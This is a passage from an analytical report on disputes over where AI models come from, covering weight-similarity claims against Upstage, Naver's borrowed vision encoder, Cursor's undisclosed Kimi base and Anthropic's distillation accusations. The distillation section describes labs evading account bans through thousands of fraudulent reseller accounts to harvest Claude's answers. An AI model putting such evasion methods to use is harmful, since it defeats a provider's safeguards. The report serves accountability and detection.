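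For example, the lists (1.2, 0.8, 1.2, 0.8) and (1.2, 1.2, 0.8, 0.8) go up and down in unrelated patterns, but their cosine is 4.00/4.16, or 0.96. Subtracting the average of 1 from every number leaves (0.2, −0.2, 0.2, −0.2) and (0.2, 0.2, −0.2, −0.2), whose cosine is 0. Most large weight matrices already have averages near zero, so a high cosine between them is much better evidence.

Upstage replied the next day with a public briefing for about 70 officials and industry representatives, and about 2,000 people watched online. According to Digital Today, its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, disclosed training logs and checkpoints. He also answered the claim that Upstage had reused GLM's tokenizer. About 80,000 of the 196,000 entries in Solar Open's vocabulary, or 41%, also appear in GLM's. Kim said that tokenizers of the same family usually share more than 70%.

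Kim pointed out that the LayerNorm weights make up about 0.0004% of the model and said this showed that the other 99.9996% was completely different, which does not follow, because Ko had not compared the other weights. A separate tokenizer is also weak evidence of separate weights, as Zhang and Goldstein's experiment with Qwen shows. The training records were the important part of Kim's reply, since they documented how the model had developed.

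Ko apologised on 3 January. In The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, he explains that he went public before checking further because the model was a matter of national interest. In the quoted apology, he says sorry for the suddenness of the allegation and does not explicitly concede that the models are unrelated. But a researcher at the internet company Kakao also concluded that Solar Open did not derive from GLM-4.5-Air, and the government let Upstage advance. This is the clearest false accusation among the seven cases.

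A ledger would not have stopped Ko from posting, but if Upstage had logged its checkpoints during training, the audience could have confirmed that the files in the briefing were months old. If Ko had known that an early checkpoint was on record, he could also have asked for it before accusing anyone.

### What counted as "from scratch"?

The facts about Naver's model were much less disputed. Its vision encoder, the component that turns images into numbers for the language model, closely matched one from Alibaba. *Will Naver's Sovereign Model Address the Technological Sovereignty Controversy?* (Lee, 2026) cites an analysis released to the developer community that put the match at 99.51%. Naver acknowledged using Alibaba's encoder and said it also had its own.

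The ministry in charge decided this broke the rules. Teams could use open-source designs but had to reset the weights and retrain them on their own data, according to The Asia Business Daily. Naver would have advanced on its scores alone. BizHankook reports that the vice-minister, Ryu Je-myung, compared using existing weights to "free-riding" on somebody else's learning.

The Asia Business Daily reports that Naver used the encoder's weights without modification, while Digital Today's *Government to add one elite team in homegrown foundation model project* reports that Naver fine-tuned them. The cosine similarity of 99.51% fits the second account better, because an exact copy would score 100%. A change at right angles to the original weight vector and about 10% as long would produce the reported score. The analysts may have compared slightly different releases, however, so the score is not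 conclusive.

Cisco's Constitution would count the encoder as a derivative in either case. It is less obvious whether one borrowed component should disqualify the whole model. A team could train its language model from random weights, add a foreign encoder and truthfully describe the language model as its own. The ministry's stricter reading suits a programme meant to reduce dependence on foreign technology, but it would make less sense for a buyer who only wants to know where the language model came from.

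Naver accepted the decision. Digital Today's *Naver Cloud not reviewing second bid for national AI project* reports that the company ruled out a second attempt. In June 2026, Naver announced its own vision encoder, HyperCLOVA X CLIP, in *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves* (2026).

A ledger could have changed the outcome here. If an entry had listed the encoder as a separate parent, with its role and hash, the ministry would have seen the issue when Naver submitted the model. The ministry could have ruled then, and Naver might have had time to substitute its own encoder. But the organisers would still have needed to decide, before the contest began, whether "from scratch" applied to every component.

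### Cursor's Composer 2

Cursor, a company that makes software for programmers, released its coding model Composer 2 on 19 March 2026. In the launch post, Cursor described the model's further training but did not name the base model. Within a day or so, reports spread that the base was Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

Outsiders could not inspect Composer 2's weights, so the evidence came from traces of the name Kimi. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that users spotted the references, while The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Moonshot's employees with the discovery. A name is weak evidence by itself, but this one was enough to make people ask where the model came from.

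Cursor confirmed the link. Its co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss" and promised to name the base of the next model from the start. The dispute was about disclosure rather than theft. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that the company used Kimi K2.5 through the hosting service Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership.

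Lee Robinson of Cursor said that about a quarter of the work came from the base. eWeek reports this as a share of the compute behind the final model, while The Decoder reports it as a share of the pretraining. If it refers to compute, Cursor used about three times as much as Moonshot, or about nine times the EU's threshold of one third, and would count as the provider of a new model under the Commission's guidelines. But the estimate is Cursor's own, and a share of compute does not measure descent, because a model can start entirely from Kimi's weights even if Cursor did most of the later training.

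An attribution clause in a licence requires anyone who uses the work to credit it. The credit can be a notice in the files, which few customers will see, or a visible name in the product. Moonshot's statement describes an authorised partnership but does not mention any duty to display Kimi's name. A separate commercial agreement can replace the terms of a public licence. Moonshot later adopted a licence for Kimi K3 that combines the two. An analyst quoted in The Indian Express describes it as open for most users but says large companies have to reach a commercial agreement.

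Attribution for code is easy to confuse with attribution for weights. Huawei cited the copyright notices in its code to show that it respected licences, and Upstage corrected the wording of a notice for code it had borrowed from Hugging Face. None of these notices could establish where the weights came from. A record that lists code and weights separately would avoid the confusion.

Fingerprints would have been of limited use against Composer 2 because Cursor kept the weights private. A ledger would have depended on Cursor's cooperation or on a rule requiring it to name the parent. Moonshot stated that Cursor used Fireworks' platform for part of the training, so Fireworks could have signed an attestation that the job started from Kimi K2.5. If Cursor had wanted to keep its base model confidential at launch, it could have made a sealed entry and used it later to prove that it had recorded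 the parent honestly.

### Anthropic's accusations of distillation

The last dispute concerns copying without transferring weights. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, accused three Chinese laboratories of using Claude's answers to train their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports a total of more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

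| Laboratory | Exchanges | Main targets | Evidence Anthropic cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, metadata traced to researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, computer vision | Metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, timing that matched its product plans |

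This is a Sybil attack in Douceur's original sense. A few organisations posed as thousands of customers, and used the false identities to make a derivative, not to multiply the votes of an existing one. Each account averaged only about 700 exchanges, so none needed to stand out. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and says the laboratories used resellers who spread requests over large networks of accounts. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

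Anthropic therefore looked for coordination between accounts, since a request for expert data analysis is ordinary on its own but unusual when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations on it. Anthropic also reports that when it released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

None of the three laboratories had replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* was published. Beijing has called such claims by American companies and politicians "groundless", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chinese AI model rivals ChatGPT, jolting Silicon Valley* (2026). Anthropic's charges against Moonshot drew new attention in July, after the release of Kimi K3. On 27 July, China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of "AI hegemonism", a political response that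 does not explain the accounts or the metadata.

Outsiders have not been able to check the evidence, which consists mainly of Anthropic's private records, although Anthropic says that industry partners saw the same behaviour in some cases. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, because it competes with the accused and uses the episode to argue for controls on chip exports. Experts told The Indian Express that the charges were serious but hard to verify, partly because the law does not clearly define the offence.

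Complete access records could show that a laboratory collected Claude's answers, but not which model it trained on them or how much difference they made. The resellers also mixed this traffic with requests from unrelated customers, which makes it harder to count. Distillation detectors might add evidence from the finished models, but models can give similar answers for other reasons.

It is also unclear what counts as descent. Most accounts treat training on Claude's step-by-step reasoning as distillation. But Anthropic says that DeepSeek also used Claude as a reward model to grade answers, and a student model trained that way might never learn to imitate text that Claude wrote.

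A public ledger could not have prevented this, and a laboratory that uses false accounts to hide its identity would be unlikely to list Claude as a teacher model. But the ledger could have strengthened Anthropic's evidence. If Anthropic had regularly logged hashes of its access records there, an independent auditor could later have confirmed that nobody had changed the records to fit the accusation, though not that they were accurate to begin with.

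The Cursor and Anthropic cases may be connected, though Anthropic does not say that Claude's answers were used to train Kimi K2.5. If they were, Composer 2 would be an American product built on a Chinese base model that had itself been trained on the answers of an American model. A record that listed only Composer 2's direct parent would omit Claude.

### How the disputes ended

Most of these disputes began with a resemblance between models, but in the later cases resemblance alone never settled one. Naver and Cursor admitted what they had used, and Upstage opened its records. Huawei and the accused Chinese laboratories have done neither, and their cases remain unresolved. Outsiders therefore depend heavily on what the accused is willing to show, though keeping records private doesn't prove guilt, since a company may have commercial reasons for it.

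The Korean cases also show that a high similarity score can be weak evidence on its own. The cosine similarity of 96.8% was nearly worthless as evidence, while the one of 99.51% was for a component that the company admitted using. An accuser who publishes such a figure should also publish the figures for unrelated models, calculated on the same kind of weights. HonestAGI did this for Pangu, which is one reason its accusation deserves more attention than Ko's.

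These disputes are an unreliable basis for estimating how common copying is, because they involve prominent models, rivals with a motive to look closely, and traces that somebody found. Nobody volunteers to investigate an obscure copy, a well-disguised one may leave no noticeable traces, and an honest derivative with a complete record gives nobody a reason to complain. The known accusations are a selected sample too. Ko's became known because Upstage answered it in public, and nobody has counted the suspicions that people checked privately and dropped.
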